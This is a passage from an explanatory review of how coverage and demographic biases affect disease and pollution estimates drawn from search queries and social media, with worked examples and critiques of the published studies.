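If the classifier makes errors at the same rates everywhere, dividing the share of residents it flags by coverage gives an estimate that rises linearly with true demand, so regions are ranked correctly. Suppose 60% of residents sought the vaccine in each of two regions, and the search data cover 10% of residents in the first region and 5% in the second. If the classifier flags half of the covered residents who sought the vaccine and 1% of those who did not, it flags 3.04% of all residents in the first region and 1.52% in the second, so demand appears twice as high in the first. Dividing by coverage gives 30.4% for both. This is about half the true rate, but calibration could correct the scale.

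Chang and colleagues estimated coverage for each ZIP code area by dividing the number of active Bing users by the census population. They counted users as active if they made at least 30 queries in a month, and assigned each user to the ZIP code that most of that user's queries seemed to come from. Coverage varied more than twofold between areas. The correction works whatever causes this variation, provided the count of users is right.

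The researchers calculated each state's figure by averaging its ZIP code areas, weighted by population, which amounts to post-stratification with places as the groups. This correction raised the correlation with CDC's state rates from 0.79 to 0.86. The gain was clearer than the one weighting brought to flu estimates, though the choice of what to count mattered even more. When the researchers counted only explicit queries such as "covid vaccine near me", the correlation was 0.62. It rose to 0.80 when they added clicks on web pages that human annotators judged to indicate vaccine seeking, and to 0.86 when they added pages identified by a neural network.

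### Errors in recognising who wants a vaccine

Dividing by coverage does not correct for a classifier that works better for some people than for others. Chang and colleagues worried mostly about differences between states, since each had its own booking sites, and searched for relevant web pages state by state. When they pooled six states instead, the procedure kept all of Tennessee's top 100 or so pages but fewer than 60% of Wyoming's.

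They then tested the neural network on pages it had not been trained on. In every state, its true positive rate was about 50% and its false positive rate about 1%. The low false positive rate is reassuring, but the true positive rate was largely determined by the threshold for accepting a page. The researchers had set that threshold at the median score of the known positive pages, so about half of those pages were bound to pass. Both rates also apply to web pages, while the formula needs rates for people.

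The tests compared states, not demographic groups. Explicit queries had to contain a vaccine term such as "vaccin", "shot" or "Pfizer", so "vacuna covid" would not have qualified. A Spanish speaker who made that search would still have been counted if they clicked on a pharmacy's booking page, but not if they found the address in the search results and went there in person. If this happened often, areas with many Hispanic residents would appear to have less demand for the vaccine than they did. The estimates show lower demand in such areas, and Chang and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier research. The lower demand probably reflects a real difference in vaccination, but the estimates could have the direction right and still exaggerate the size of the difference.

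The formula also depends on Bing users being as likely to want the vaccine as everyone else in their ZIP code area. Suppose that half of an area's residents are older, and that 90% of the older half and 50% of the younger half want the vaccine. Suppose also that 5% of the older residents and 20% of the younger ones use Bing. The true rate is 70%, but four-fifths of the Bing users are younger, so even a perfect classifier would give 58%. Weighting by place can't correct this. If every area had the same mix of ages and the same pattern of Bing use, all the estimates would give too much weight to younger people's demand, but they could still correlate perfectly with official rates if demand in the two age groups rose and fell together.

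The search-based estimates agree less closely with official vaccination rates in smaller areas. The correlation was 0.68 for counties, 0.55 for ZIP code areas in California and 0.47 for those in 16 large cities. Errors in the official data are partly responsible. Some areas reported vaccination rates above 100%, and the figures for Philadelphia, Chicago and New York apparently left out residents vaccinated elsewhere, who tended to have higher incomes. Among counties, the correlation was higher where CDC's records were more complete. Even so, the estimates are least certain for the small areas where official rates are most often missing and search data would be most useful.

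### Weighting cities by their past outbreaks

Researchers can also reweight places without knowing anything about who lives in them. Huang, Wang and colleagues (*Towards Identifying and Reducing the Bias of Disease Information*, 2016) did this for hand, foot and mouth disease, a viral infection that mostly affects children under five. They used searches for 11 terms on Baidu, China's main search engine, in the 21 cities of Guangdong province between 2009 and 2011. About 60% of the province's population had internet access in 2011.

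Their method came from work on estimating disease in a region from an unrepresentative set of hospitals, with cities in place of the hospitals. It uses past cases to work out what share of the province's total each city usually has. The weights must then satisfy:

Σ (weight × city's usual share of cases) = 1

If two cities usually have 20% and 10% of the province's cases, weights of 3 and 4 would work, because 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 = 1. Many other pairs would also work. The method picks the set of weights with the smallest expected error, based on how closely cases in different cities have risen and fallen together. Two cities whose outbreaks always coincide give much the same information, so including both helps less than including two whose outbreaks differ.

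Huang and colleagues added cities in order of how well their searches correlated with their cases, and the fit was best with ten. Weighted searches from those ten correlated with cases in the whole province at 0.864, compared with 0.80 for the unweighted total of all 21. In a model that also used past cases, the average error was 749 cases a week with the reweighted searches and 844 with the original ones, a reduction of 11%. A model using only past cases had an average error of 955.

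These gains are probably somewhat inflated. The researchers chose the ten cities by their performance in the same three years they used for the test, and a city can do well in one period by luck. The weights also come from past cases, which assumes that searches follow the same geographical pattern as cases. The method is therefore closer to calibration than to post-stratification, and it would perform poorly in an outbreak that spread in a new way.

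It also handles unreliable places in the opposite way from a demographic correction such as post-stratification, which gives more weight to people who search too little. Huang and colleagues dropped the 11 cities where searches tracked the disease least well and inferred their cases from the other ten. This may be sensible for a provincial total, but if the disease broke out only in one of the dropped cities, searches there would not affect the estimate.

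The combined search index followed the disease more closely in the less developed cities outside the Pearl River Delta than in the richer ones within it. Searches about treatment and prevention showed the opposite pattern. Huang and colleagues suggest that news and government policy easily disturb general searches, and that the specialised terms appeal more to the teachers, researchers and hospital staff who are common in the delta.

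### When weighting makes predictions worse

Twitter data provide the most thorough test of whether demographic weights improve predictions. *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media* (Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues, 2021) used the words in tweets by 6 million people to predict four figures for about 2,000 US counties: deaths from heart disease, suicides, life satisfaction and the share of adults in poor or fair health. Twitter did not supply users' ages or incomes, so the researchers estimated age, gender, income and education from the language of their tweets. They then weighted each user by their demographic group's share of the county's population divided by that group's share of the county's Twitter users.

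Standard weights mostly made the predictions worse. The first column of figures below gives the average correlation between predicted and actual values, which was 0.640 without weights. The second column gives the results after two of the repairs described below.

| Characteristics used for weighting | Standard weights | After redistribution and merging of small groups |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.487 | 0.624 |
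| Gender | 0.641 | 0.639 |
| Income | 0.599 | 0.674 |
| Education | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| All four | 0.541 | 0.634 |

The researchers used raking for all four characteristics together. Raking adjusts the weights to match the census on one characteristic at a time, repeating until all of them match.

Giorgi and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that the demographic estimates were distorted. Programs that estimate age or income from text place too many people near the average of their training data. The estimated typical age of Twitter users was 22, while national surveys implied about 29. Weights based on such estimates correct for an imbalance that is partly an error in the estimates. Income was especially hard to estimate, with a correlation of only 0.41 between estimated and true values.

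The other cause is noise from large weights. Some counties had only 100 users to divide among 11 age groups, so a few people could represent most of the older population. This helps explain why weighting by education, which had only two groups, worked better than weighting by age.

The researchers made three changes. They first stretched out the estimated ages and incomes until the national distribution matched a Pew Research Center survey of who uses Twitter. They also merged neighbouring groups, such as adjacent age brackets, until each contained a minimum number of users, and 50 worked well. Finally, they added a few imaginary users to each county, distributed like its census population:

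adjusted sample share = (users in group + k × population share) / (all users + k)

Suppose a group makes up 10% of a county's population but only one of its 100 Twitter users. That user's weight would normally be 10. With k = 10, the adjusted share is 2/110, or 1.8%, and the weight falls to 5.5. Larger values of k bring all weights closer to 1, and a weight of 1 means no correction.

With all three changes, weighting by income alone raised the average correlation to 0.677. Most of the improvement came from life satisfaction, where the correlation rose from 0.445 to 0.542, while the correlation for heart disease rose only from 0.753 to 0.769. The researchers chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy on these four outcomes, so a new outcome would probably benefit less. Weighting by age still did not help much, even though Twitter users are much younger than the population.

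If the argument for calibration is right, a model fitted to official county figures can already allow for an excess of young users that is similar everywhere, so demographic weights would add little but noise. They can improve the predictions only where the imbalance differs between places in a way the model has not learned. Weighting should therefore help a flu model most when an outbreak has an unusual mix of patients, and a test over two ordinary winters might show almost no benefit.

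A search company that knew its users' ages would not have to guess them from text. It would still have too little data on some groups, and this would probably be a bigger problem than it was for Twitter, because a rare event such as a flu search leaves far fewer observations than a person's entire history of tweets.

### Agreement with totals and the use of neighbourhood data

These studies judge a correction mainly by whether the final estimates agree with official totals for places. Wojcik and colleagues compared theirs with national ILI and state case counts, and Huang and colleagues with cases in a whole province. Errors for different groups can cancel out in a total, so this test can favour the worse model. Suppose a population is half younger people and half older people, and 5% of each group has flu. A model that estimates 7% for younger people and 3% for older people gets the total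 right. A model that estimates 5% and 4% is closer for both groups, but its total is half a percentage point too low.

A good correction could also look like a failure, because giving people who can't afford a doctor their proper weight might move the estimates away from the clinic figures, which leave those people out. Chang and colleagues came closest to testing accuracy by group, since their ZIP code areas differ widely in income and race. However, their correlations pool rich and poor areas, so they don't show whether the estimates were equally accurate in both.

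Researchers who use a neighbourhood's characteristics in place of the searcher's can also misjudge who is searching. If a quarter of a ZIP code's residents are poor but nearly everyone searching there is well off, census data on the ZIP code won't show the difference. Researchers have rarely been able to measure how much this matters, because they would need to know each person's status as well as the neighbourhood's.

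Phone records from Santiago, Chile, made such a comparison possible. Ferres and Gauvin (2026), in *Correcting socioeconomic bias in mobile phone mobility estimates*, used them to measure how far people typically move around the city. The phone company had assigned each customer to one of five socioeconomic groups. The richest group was the most under-represented, with 14% of the users but 31% of the population, which shows that the direction of coverage bias depends on the data source. Ferres and Gauvin ran one MRP model with each user's group, gender and district, and another with the district alone:

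| | No correction | District only | Group, gender and district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole city | 24.2 km | 19.4 km | 20.2 km |
| Poorest group | 21.5 km | 18.2 km | 14.4 km |

For the poorest group, the model with only districts made 47% of the correction the full model made. The true share may be lower, because part of the drop in both models comes from a change in the type of average rather than from who was in the sample. The full model is also only the best available estimate of the truth. But for the city as a whole, the two models differ by less than a kilometre, so a researcher who compared only the citywide figures would have concluded that district data were nearly good enough.

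## Are predictions less accurate for poorer and minority groups?

Few researchers have compared predictions with outcomes separately for each group, which is necessary to test whether predictions from search data are less accurate for poor people. In the best-known test, Scarpino and colleagues found much larger errors in poor neighbourhoods than in rich ones, but they found this with clinic data as well as with search data.

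### Flu admissions in Dallas–Fort Worth

Scarpino and colleagues obtained records of hospital admissions for influenza from 2007 to 2012 in 305 ZIP codes around Dallas and Fort Worth, Texas. They sorted the ZIP codes into quartiles by the share of residents below the federal poverty line. This share was under 8% in the richest quartile and between 21% and 48% in the poorest.

They then fitted a separate model to each quartile to predict admissions one week ahead:

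log(expected admissions) = constant + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …

Each x is a surveillance measurement from earlier weeks, and each h is a curve whose shape can differ between quartiles. The researchers used three measurements from every data series: the latest value, how fast it was changing, and whether that change was speeding up. Google Flu Trends supplied six series, one for Texas and five for cities in the area. The other sources were ILINet and BioSense 2.0, a CDC system that recorded the share of emergency department visits for respiratory infections.

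The researchers fitted the models to the first 60% of the weeks and tested them on the rest. These are the RMSEs, in weekly admissions per million residents:

| Data used | Richest quartile | Second | Third | Poorest quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILINet | 1.69 | 2.41 | 2.29 | 5.12 |
| BioSense | 1.55 | 1.95 | 2.51 | 2.60 |
| Google Flu Trends | 1.38 | 1.34 | 2.16 | 2.68 |
| ILINet and Google Flu Trends | 1.42 | 1.35 | 2.17 | 2.75 |
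| All three | 1.44 | 1.53 | 2.12 | 2.64 |

Predictions based on Google Flu Trends alone had nearly twice as much error in the poorest quartile as in the richest. Those based on ILINet alone had three times as much. A second test predicted each week using a model fitted to all the other weeks. The errors were 1.33 and 3.63 for Google Flu Trends and 1.45 and 4.04 for ILINet.

Search data did no worse for the poorest quartile than clinic data did, as Scarpino and colleagues acknowledge. They are more pessimistic in their abstract, where they write that adding newer data to ILINet "fails to ameliorate" its weakness in poor areas. Yet in the first test, adding Google Flu Trends to ILINet cut the error in the poorest quartile from 5.12 to 2.75 and the gap between the poorest and richest quartiles from 3.4 to 1.3. The improvement in the second test was smaller, from 4.04 to 3.29.

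### Could more illness explain the larger errors?

The poorest quartile had two to three times as many flu admissions per resident as the richest. Errors tend to grow with the number of admissions, and dividing them by population does not correct for the difference in admission rates.

Even a model based on everyone's exact risk would be wrong by chance in most weeks. Under the Poisson distribution, which Scarpino and colleagues assumed, the typical chance error is the square root of the expected count. If two districts of a million people average 4 and 12 admissions a week, a perfect model will have an RMSE of 2 in the first and about 3.5 in the second. Real models also make errors in proportion to the level of illness. A model whose predictions are always 25% too low will miss one admission in the first district and three in the second.

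An admission rate two to three times as high should thus make the errors 1.4 to 1.7 times as large if they are all due to chance, and two to three times as large if they are proportional to the rate. Google Flu Trends' errors for the poorest quartile were 1.9 times as large as for the richest in the first test and 2.7 times as large in the second. Relative to the number of admissions, the predictions may have been about as good for both groups.

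Scarpino and colleagues replied to this objection by simulating the same flu epidemic in two populations, assuming that surveillance detected 10% of cases in each. In one population 10% of cases led to a hospital admission, and in the other 90% did. The model accounted for 99.86% of the variation in admissions in the first population and 99.93% in the second, so more admissions made the predictions slightly better. In a 2018 preprint, they concluded that higher hospitalisation rates could not explain the disparity. In the published article, they say only that a higher rate should make predictions more precise if all else is equal.

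However, the simulation measured accuracy as the share of variation that a model accounts for, while the Dallas errors are in admissions per resident. The second simulated population had nine times as many admissions as the first, so its variance was about 81 times as large, and the unexplained share of that variance was half as large. Its typical error per resident would therefore have been about 9 × √0.5, or 6.4, times as large. On the measure used for Dallas, the simulation supports the objection.

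The researchers also shuffled the ZIP codes into four random groups 10,000 times and almost never saw a gap as large as the real one, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But each random group mixes rich and poor ZIP codes, so the groups have similar admission rates, and the shuffling cannot separate the effect of low-quality data from the effect of more illness.

Scarpino and colleagues also found that admissions in the poorest ZIP codes rose and fell together more closely than elsewhere, which should have made them easier to predict. This seems to support their inference that the surveillance data under-sampled poor people. But higher admission counts could also explain why these ZIP codes moved together, because random variation disturbs a series less when the counts are larger.

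The study used Google Flu Trends data for whole cities, and the researchers had no separate counts of searches from poor ZIP codes. They write that they could not directly assess whether poorer people were under-represented, and they present low coverage of this group as speculation.

The study also does not test the critics' main fear, that searches will lead a health department to underestimate need in poor areas. The researchers fitted a separate model to each quartile's hospital records, so calibration could correct for consistently lower search volume in any quartile. They found no systematic over- or underestimation in any of the four. A department that applied a single model to the whole city might well find such errors.

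### The opposite result across cities

*Google Flu Trends Spatial Variability Validated Against Emergency Department Influenza-Related Visits* (Klembczyk, Jalalpour and colleagues, 2016) compared Google's flu estimates with weekly emergency visits for flu and pneumonia in 19 US cities from 2005 to 2011. The correlation ranged from 0.67 in Newark to 0.93 in Knoxville, with a median of 0.84. It was higher in cities with lower socioeconomic status, measured by combining income, schooling and employment. It was unrelated to the share of Black or Hispanic residents, although Google's US model used only English search terms.

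The choice of measure may explain part of the conflict with the Dallas results. Correlation does not depend on scale, so it does not fall just because a city has more illness and therefore larger errors. It may even rise, because more visits give a smoother curve. Klembczyk and colleagues also suggest that poorer people rely more on emergency departments, in which case emergency visits would include a larger share of flu cases in poorer cities.

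This is weak evidence that search-based predictions are more accurate for poor people. The researchers tested 15 city characteristics and looked for P values below 0.10, so one or two would pass by chance, and five did. Socioeconomic status was among them only after the researchers removed Newark as an outlier. With Newark included, the Hispanic share was significant and socioeconomic status was not. A comparison between cities also can't show who within a poor city did the searching.

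### Asthma admissions by sex, age and race

Portela, Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Demographic and Clinical Subgroups in Google Trends Data*, used hospital records for groups of patients instead of using neighbourhoods as a substitute. They studied weekly asthma admissions in Portugal, Spain and Brazil from 2012 to 2016, along with Google searches about the common cold, which often triggers asthma attacks.

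The researchers fitted a separate model for each group to predict admissions from past admissions, the usual yearly cycle and searches. They fitted each model on three years of data and tested it on the year starting in June 2015. In the table, the first correlation is between predicted and actual admissions in the test year, and the last is between searches alone and admissions over the whole period.

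| Country and group | Correlation of predictions (95% interval) | Average weekly error, in admissions | Correlation of searches alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal: women | 0.75 (0.57–0.85) | 26.3 | 0.47 |
| Portugal: men | 0.52 (0.26–0.71) | 6.5 | 0.41 |
| Portugal: 65 and over | 0.70 (0.51–0.83) | 14.9 | 0.38 |
| Portugal: 18–64 | 0.56 (0.38–0.70) | 27.8 | 0.43 |
| Spain: women | 0.83 (0.65–0.92) | 111.2 | 0.79 |
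| Spain: men | 0.51 (0.22–0.72) | 49.1 | 0.63 |
| Spain: 65 and over | 0.88 (0.74–0.95) | 101.9 | 0.69 |
| Spain: 18–64 | 0.76 (0.59–0.88) | 30.1 | 0.81 |
| Brazil: women | 0.89 (0.81–0.93) | 71.8 | 0.86 |
| Brazil: men | 0.91 (0.83–0.94) | 75.1 | 0.85 |
| Brazil: 65 and over | 0.83 (0.71–0.90) | 32.8 | 0.74 |
| Brazil: 18–64 | 0.82 (0.69–0.89) | 44.6 | 0.70 |
| Brazil: White | 0.92 (0.84–0.95) | 40.8 | 0.86 |
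| Brazil: Black or Brown | 0.87 (0.75–0.93) | 71.1 | 0.85 |

Portela and colleagues conclude that models based on Google Trends may perform differently in different groups, but the intervals overlap in every pair. Performance can still differ when intervals overlap, especially when both series cover the same weeks, but the researchers did not test the differences. The gap between women and men in Portugal and Spain is large enough to take seriously, while the gap between White and Black or Brown patients in Brazil is only 0.05 and could easily be due to chance.

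In Portugal and Spain, predictions for women had higher correlations than predictions for men, but also much larger absolute errors. Higher admissions among women could explain both results, since larger numbers give smoother curves and larger absolute errors. Portela and colleagues plot each group's weekly admissions but do not list the numbers, so readers can only roughly estimate the errors as percentages.

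The Portuguese figure for women is also hard to believe. The parent study, *Prediction of Asthma Hospitalizations for the Common Cold Using Google Trends* (Sousa-Pinto, Halonen and colleagues, 2021), reported an average error of 5 admissions a week for all of Portugal, or about 23%, which implies a national total of around 20 a week. An average error of 26 for women alone would be larger than that total. Either the figure is mistaken or the model for women got the ups and downs roughly right but the overall level wrong, an error that a correlation would not reveal.

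Even if the gap in accuracy between groups is real, the search data may not be the cause. If men's admissions are fewer and more erratic, for example, a model that used only past admissions would also do worse for men. Portela and colleagues don't report a model without search data for any group, and Sousa-Pinto and colleagues don't report one for the countries as a whole.

In Brazil, searches alone correlated almost equally well with admissions of White patients and of Black or Brown patients, so there is little sign that unequal searching caused the gap in predictions. In Portugal and Spain, searches alone followed younger adults' admissions more closely than older people's, but the full models did better for older people, probably because of the data on their past admissions. The strongest evidence of behaviour bias comes from Spain, where searches alone tracked women's admissions clearly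 better than men's (correlations of 0.79 and 0.63). Portela and colleagues suggest that this is partly because women search for health information more often, sometimes for family members.

### Asthma and lung disease by neighbourhood

Abdur Rehman and Counts (2021) studied much smaller areas in *Neighborhood level chronic respiratory disease prevalence estimation using search query data*. They used Bing searches to estimate how common asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease often caused by smoking, were in 23,897 US census tracts, which average about 4,000 residents each.

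From 11.5 billion queries made in 2018, the researchers kept those containing any of 88 keywords, such as "wheezing", "inhaler" and "cigarette". They calculated each keyword's share of all queries in a tract and averaged it with the shares in the seven nearest tracts to reduce noise. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then estimated illness from these shares.

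Estimates based on searches alone correlated with the CDC's figures for the same tracts at 0.76 for asthma and 0.69 for COPD. Adding the state, satellite data on land use and census data raised the correlations to 0.91 and 0.88. The sample included both rich and poor tracts, so the result might suggest that searches can reveal illness in either.

However, CDC estimates asthma rates in each tract rather than measuring them. It uses MRP, the method that Wojcik and colleagues applied to flu searches. CDC first uses a national telephone survey to estimate a person's chance of having asthma from their age, sex, race and education and their county's poverty rate. It then applies those chances to census counts of the people living in each small area. CDC's *PLACES Data FAQs* explain that each local estimate depends "mainly upon the demographic characteristics of that local area". The model adjusts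 for differences between states and counties that demographics do not explain, but not for such differences between tracts.

A search model can therefore match CDC's figures by detecting who lives in a tract, even if it can't tell who is ill. The most useful keyword for both diseases was "juul", an e-cigarette brand, and "vape" was also in the top three for both. The word "asthma" was not among the top five for asthma. Abdur Rehman and Counts suggest that people in tracts with more lung disease are looking for alternatives to smoking. But interest in e-cigarettes probably also varies with age, education and race, which CDC used to calculate its figures.

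Suppose two tracts in the same county have the same mix of residents, but one lies beside a motorway. Asthma affects 15% of adults in that tract and 8% in the other. CDC's model might give 11% for both. If predictions from search data captured the true difference, they would look wrong when compared with CDC's figures.

The published table of results does not include a model using only census data, which would have shown how much search data added beyond demographics alone. *Mammography screening in Tennessee* acknowledges a similar problem in comparing CDC's tract estimates with census variables, since the two are partly based on the same data.

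In *Comparison of Methods for Estimating Prevalence of Chronic Diseases and Health Behaviors*, Wang, Holt and colleagues (2017) at the CDC checked the method against a separate survey in Boston. Across 15 neighbourhoods, the modelled and surveyed rates correlated at 0.89 for diabetes but only 0.33 for asthma, which was not statistically significant. Across 25 ZIP codes, the asthma correlation was 0.53. The model put asthma between 10.4% and 13.3% in every neighbourhood, while the survey's figures ranged from 6.3% to 18.5%. Some of the survey's wider range is sampling error, since it had only about 490 respondents per neighbourhood. Still, the model seems to miss much of the local variation in asthma that a search signal would need to detect.

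Other checks have been more favourable. *Association Between Observed Climate Change and Cardiovascular Disease in the United States* reports that smaller studies found high correlations between the tract estimates and health records, though nobody has validated the estimates nationwide. Frequent updates are a main attraction of search data, but their accuracy is harder to check. The State of Oregon's *Local Level Data* warns that the CDC estimates do not support tracking local changes over time.

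Abdur Rehman and Counts did not compare accuracy between rich and poor tracts or between racial groups, and they say they do not know the demographics of the people who searched. To protect privacy, they left out tracts with fewer than 50 users in the sample, which may have removed some of the places where coverage is worst.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Two large, more recent studies compare prediction accuracy across groups, although neither isolates the effect of searches. *Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub's case prediction models* (Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025) examined 36 models that forecast weekly COVID-19 cases in US counties between July 2020 and October 2022. About half of the models used data on people's movements. The researchers lacked case counts by race, so they tested whether errors were larger in counties with larger minority populations, adjusting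 for state, age and some common illnesses.

Prediction errors were larger in counties with a larger share of Hispanic residents, slightly smaller in those with a larger share of Black residents, and much smaller in those with a larger share of Asian residents. Errors were about 6.5% larger in small towns and rural areas than in big metropolitan areas.

Abrar and colleagues write that errors rose by 21.6% for every 1% increase in the Hispanic population. This cannot be right, because a county with a Hispanic share 40 percentage points higher would then have errors about 2,500 times as large. The figure is more plausibly the difference in errors between a county with no Hispanic residents and one where everyone is Hispanic. The study also has the same weakness as the Dallas study, because it divides errors by population without controlling for how many cases each county had.

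The other comparison, from October 2026, used a Google system that combines search trends with data on maps, weather, air quality and how busy places are. The system summarises each place as a list of numbers. Muslim, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026), in *Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models*, tested whether these numbers helped to predict depression after childbirth in a survey of 332,970 American mothers. The numbers improved predictions in states that were not in the model's training data. They could not replace information about each mother's socioeconomic circumstances, and they did not close the gaps in screening accuracy between demographic groups.

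Coarse location data probably limited the system's predictions. The researchers had only 87 locations, each the urban or rural part of a state, so the data were identical for rich and poor mothers in the same state's cities. Finer location data might improve the predictions. The system also combines several kinds of data, so the result can't show whether search data helped some groups more than others.

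### How to audit accuracy by group

*Toward Drift-Aware Multimodal Early Warning for Acute Exacerbations*, a 2026 article on COPD, recommends that future models report their performance by age, socioeconomic status and urban or rural residence. Those figures would be useful, but they would not show whether searches cause a gap. For that, researchers would need to run the same model with and without search data for each group. Suppose they did so for two groups of a million people and got these results:

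| | Richer group | Poorer group |
|---|---|---|
| Average admissions per week | 10 | 30 |
| RMSE without searches | 5.0 | 12.0 |
| RMSE with searches | 4.0 | 10.8 |
| RMSE with searches, as a share of average admissions | 40% | 36% |
| Reduction in error from adding searches | 20% | 10% |

The prediction error per resident is 2.7 times as large in the poorer group, but relative to the number of admissions it is slightly smaller. Adding search data reduces the error by only half as much in the poorer group as in the other group. Only this last comparison is about the effect of search data.

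Auditors of medical AI also have to separate poor performance from differences in how common an illness is. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI (2026)* reports that the accuracy of a program that detects enlarged hearts ranged from 61% to 92% across groups of patients, perhaps partly because the condition affected 8% of some groups and 61% of others. Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the program detects, does not depend directly on how common the condition is, and it ranged from 10% to 98%. Sensitivity alone can still mislead, because in the group where it was 98%, the program also flagged almost every healthy patient. An audit of flu estimates should likewise report both the average over- or underestimate and the typical size of the errors for each group.

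Groups can also differ in ways that affect accuracy but are unrelated to searching. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness (2025)* recommends controlling for such differences where they explain a gap in performance. Age would be an obvious factor to control for in Dallas, where poverty was associated with more flu admissions among people under 65 but not among older people.

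According to the same paper, researchers cannot detect bias in recorded outcomes from the data alone, so hospital and clinic records are a poor basis for the audit if they miss poorer people who do not seek care. A better basis would be a random sample of households whose members report symptoms and take flu tests every week, whether or not they see a doctor. The sample would have to include people without internet access.

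Researchers should test both a single model fitted to the whole population and separate models fitted to each group. Testing the single model would show whether a health department without local figures would underestimate illness in poor areas, and testing the separate models would show whether local calibration could correct this.

To find the cause of any gap, some participants would also have to let researchers link their searches to their symptoms, as Wojcik and colleagues' panel members did. The researchers could then compare how often equally ill people in each group search, and use the household sample to estimate how many people in each group never use a search engine. Wojcik and colleagues' panel was far too small to detect moderate differences, so the new one would need tens of thousands of members, including extra recruits from small minorities. It would also have to run for several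 winters, because researchers cannot tell from one or two flu seasons, even with hundreds of weekly figures, how a model performs when an epidemic affects an unusual mix of people.

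## Does the same bias affect the monitoring of air pollution and smoke?

Pollution studies avoid one weakness of the flu studies, because their reference data come from air monitors and don't depend on who goes to the doctor. For some pollutants, the conditions for calibration also hold better than they do for illness. Ozone forms in sunlight over a whole region, so nearly everyone in a city is exposed to more of it on the same days. A model fitted to past readings can then be accurate even if only half the city searches. But nitrogen dioxide comes largely from traffic and can vary from street to street, so exposure may rise in only one district, as in the earlier example of an outbreak confined to group B.

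In some ways, searches are a poorer guide to dirty air than to illness. People with flu usually know that they are ill, but nobody can see ozone or, at ordinary levels, nitrogen dioxide. People search because they see haze, smell smoke, have a cough that could have many causes, or have read a warning. Warnings usually rest on readings from monitors, so the searches they prompt add little to what the authorities already know. One of the terms Lin and colleagues tracked was "code red", a US air-quality alert level. People in a town without a monitor may get fewer warnings and so search less, however dirty their air is.

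### Detecting pollution in ten American cities

Lin and colleagues tested whether searches could detect high levels of ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles (PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres across) in the ten largest US metropolitan areas. They classed a day as polluted if the median reading across a city's monitors was more than one standard deviation above that city's average. For fine particles, the threshold ranged from 10.6 micrograms per cubic metre in Miami to 18.7 in Los Angeles. Most days they classed as polluted were still within the legal standard.

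The researchers started with 51 search terms for symptoms, sights and sources of pollution, then used Google Correlate and a measure of similarity in meaning to expand the list to 152. Searches tend to lag behind pollution, so the models used each day's searches to estimate the previous day's pollution. The weather data were temperature, humidity and dew point.

The researchers compared two standard methods, logistic regression and random forests, with long short-term memory (LSTM) neural networks. An LSTM processes a series one day at a time and retains information from earlier days. Some versions also represented the meaning of each search term as a list of numbers, so that the model could treat "cough" and "coughing" as related. The researchers fitted the models to data from 2007 to 2014, tuned them on 2015 and 2016, and tested them on 2017 and 2018.

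Accuracy, the share of days a model classifies correctly, is misleading here because most days are clean. A more useful measure is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall)

Precision is the share of flagged days that were polluted, and recall is the share of polluted days that the model flagged. For each combination of data, the table gives the accuracy of the model with the best F1 score, followed by that score out of 100 in brackets.

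| Data used | Ozone | Nitrogen dioxide | Fine particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (call every day clean) | 86.5% (0) | 86.8% (0) | 92.7% (0) |
| None (call every day polluted) | 13.5% (23.7) | 13.2% (23.3) | 7.3% (13.7) |
| Searches | 69.6% (32.4) | 56.8% (27.7) | 78.3% (10.7) |
| Weather | 78.8% (50.6) | 72.5% (41.3) | 67.9% (24.7) |
| Weather and searches | 81.9% (50.7) | 74.2% (41.5) | 85.4% (27.0) |
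| Weather and past pollution | 87.0% (63.0) | 84.6% (55.6) | 85.3% (43.2) |
| Weather, past pollution and searches | 87.6% (63.8) | 83.8% (54.6) | 89.7% (47.4) |

Lin and colleagues conclude that adding searches to weather data improves the detection of all three pollutants. But the accuracies they highlight, 82%, 74% and 85%, are all lower than a model would achieve by labeling every day clean. The F1 scores show that the models did detect some pollution, but adding searches to weather data raised the best score by only 0.1 points for ozone, 0.2 for nitrogen dioxide and 2.3 for fine particles.

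Even these gains may be partly luck, because they come from comparing the best of seven models that used search data with the best of three that didn't. The researchers ran logistic regression, random forests and the basic LSTM both with and without search data, and adding it lowered the F1 score in all nine comparisons. Only the versions that used the meaning of the search terms did better, and those had no counterpart without search data.

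For fine particles, models using only searches did no better than chance. The published scores imply that the best one flagged about 17% of all days and about 18% of polluted days. Searches alone did contain some information about ozone, but much of it may have reflected the time of year. In Atlanta in 2016, searches for "cough" were less common when ozone was high (a correlation of −0.38), probably because ozone peaks in warm weather and colds peak in winter. Temperature readings provide the same information more reliably, which may be why searches added so little to the weather data.

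Results also varied between cities. For ozone, adding searches to weather data raised the F1 score in eight of the ten cities but lowered it from 53.3 to 41.9 in Dallas and from 48.7 to 42.7 in Atlanta. Lin and colleagues suggest that searches could be a useful alternative to monitors in Philadelphia and Houston, where accuracy was about as high with weather and searches as with weather and past readings. But the F1 score was about 6 points higher with past readings than with searches in Philadelphia, and about 8 points higher in Houston.

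### What a city-wide figure leaves out

A single figure for a metropolitan area cannot show which districts have dirty air. Suppose a city has five monitors. Four read 8, 9, 9 and 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter, and the fifth, beside a port, reads 30. The median is 9, so the day counts as clean. If people near the port search for "difficulty breathing" and the model flags the day as polluted, the researchers will record a false alarm. During fitting, such days would reduce the weight of that query in the model. Calibration would therefore suppress a correct signal from the people most exposed, as it can with illness among people who never see a doctor.

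Using the median stops one faulty monitor from distorting the record, but it also prevents the study from detecting the kind of error that critics worry about most. Lin and colleagues did not compare accuracy between districts or demographic groups. They acknowledge that searches may not reflect the population's make-up or experiences, but argue that fitting to monitor data automatically removes some of the resulting bias. They leave the remaining bias to future research.

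### Wildfire smoke and the choice of search terms

Smoke is easier to notice than ozone, and searches respond to it much more clearly. In *Exposures and Behavioral Responses to Wildfire Smoke*, Burke, Heft-Neal and colleagues (2021) used weekly Google searches from 2016 to 2020 to study how people react to smoke in US media markets, which are groups of counties that share television stations. They did not try to estimate smoke from searches, but their results show how the choice of search terms could bias such an estimate.

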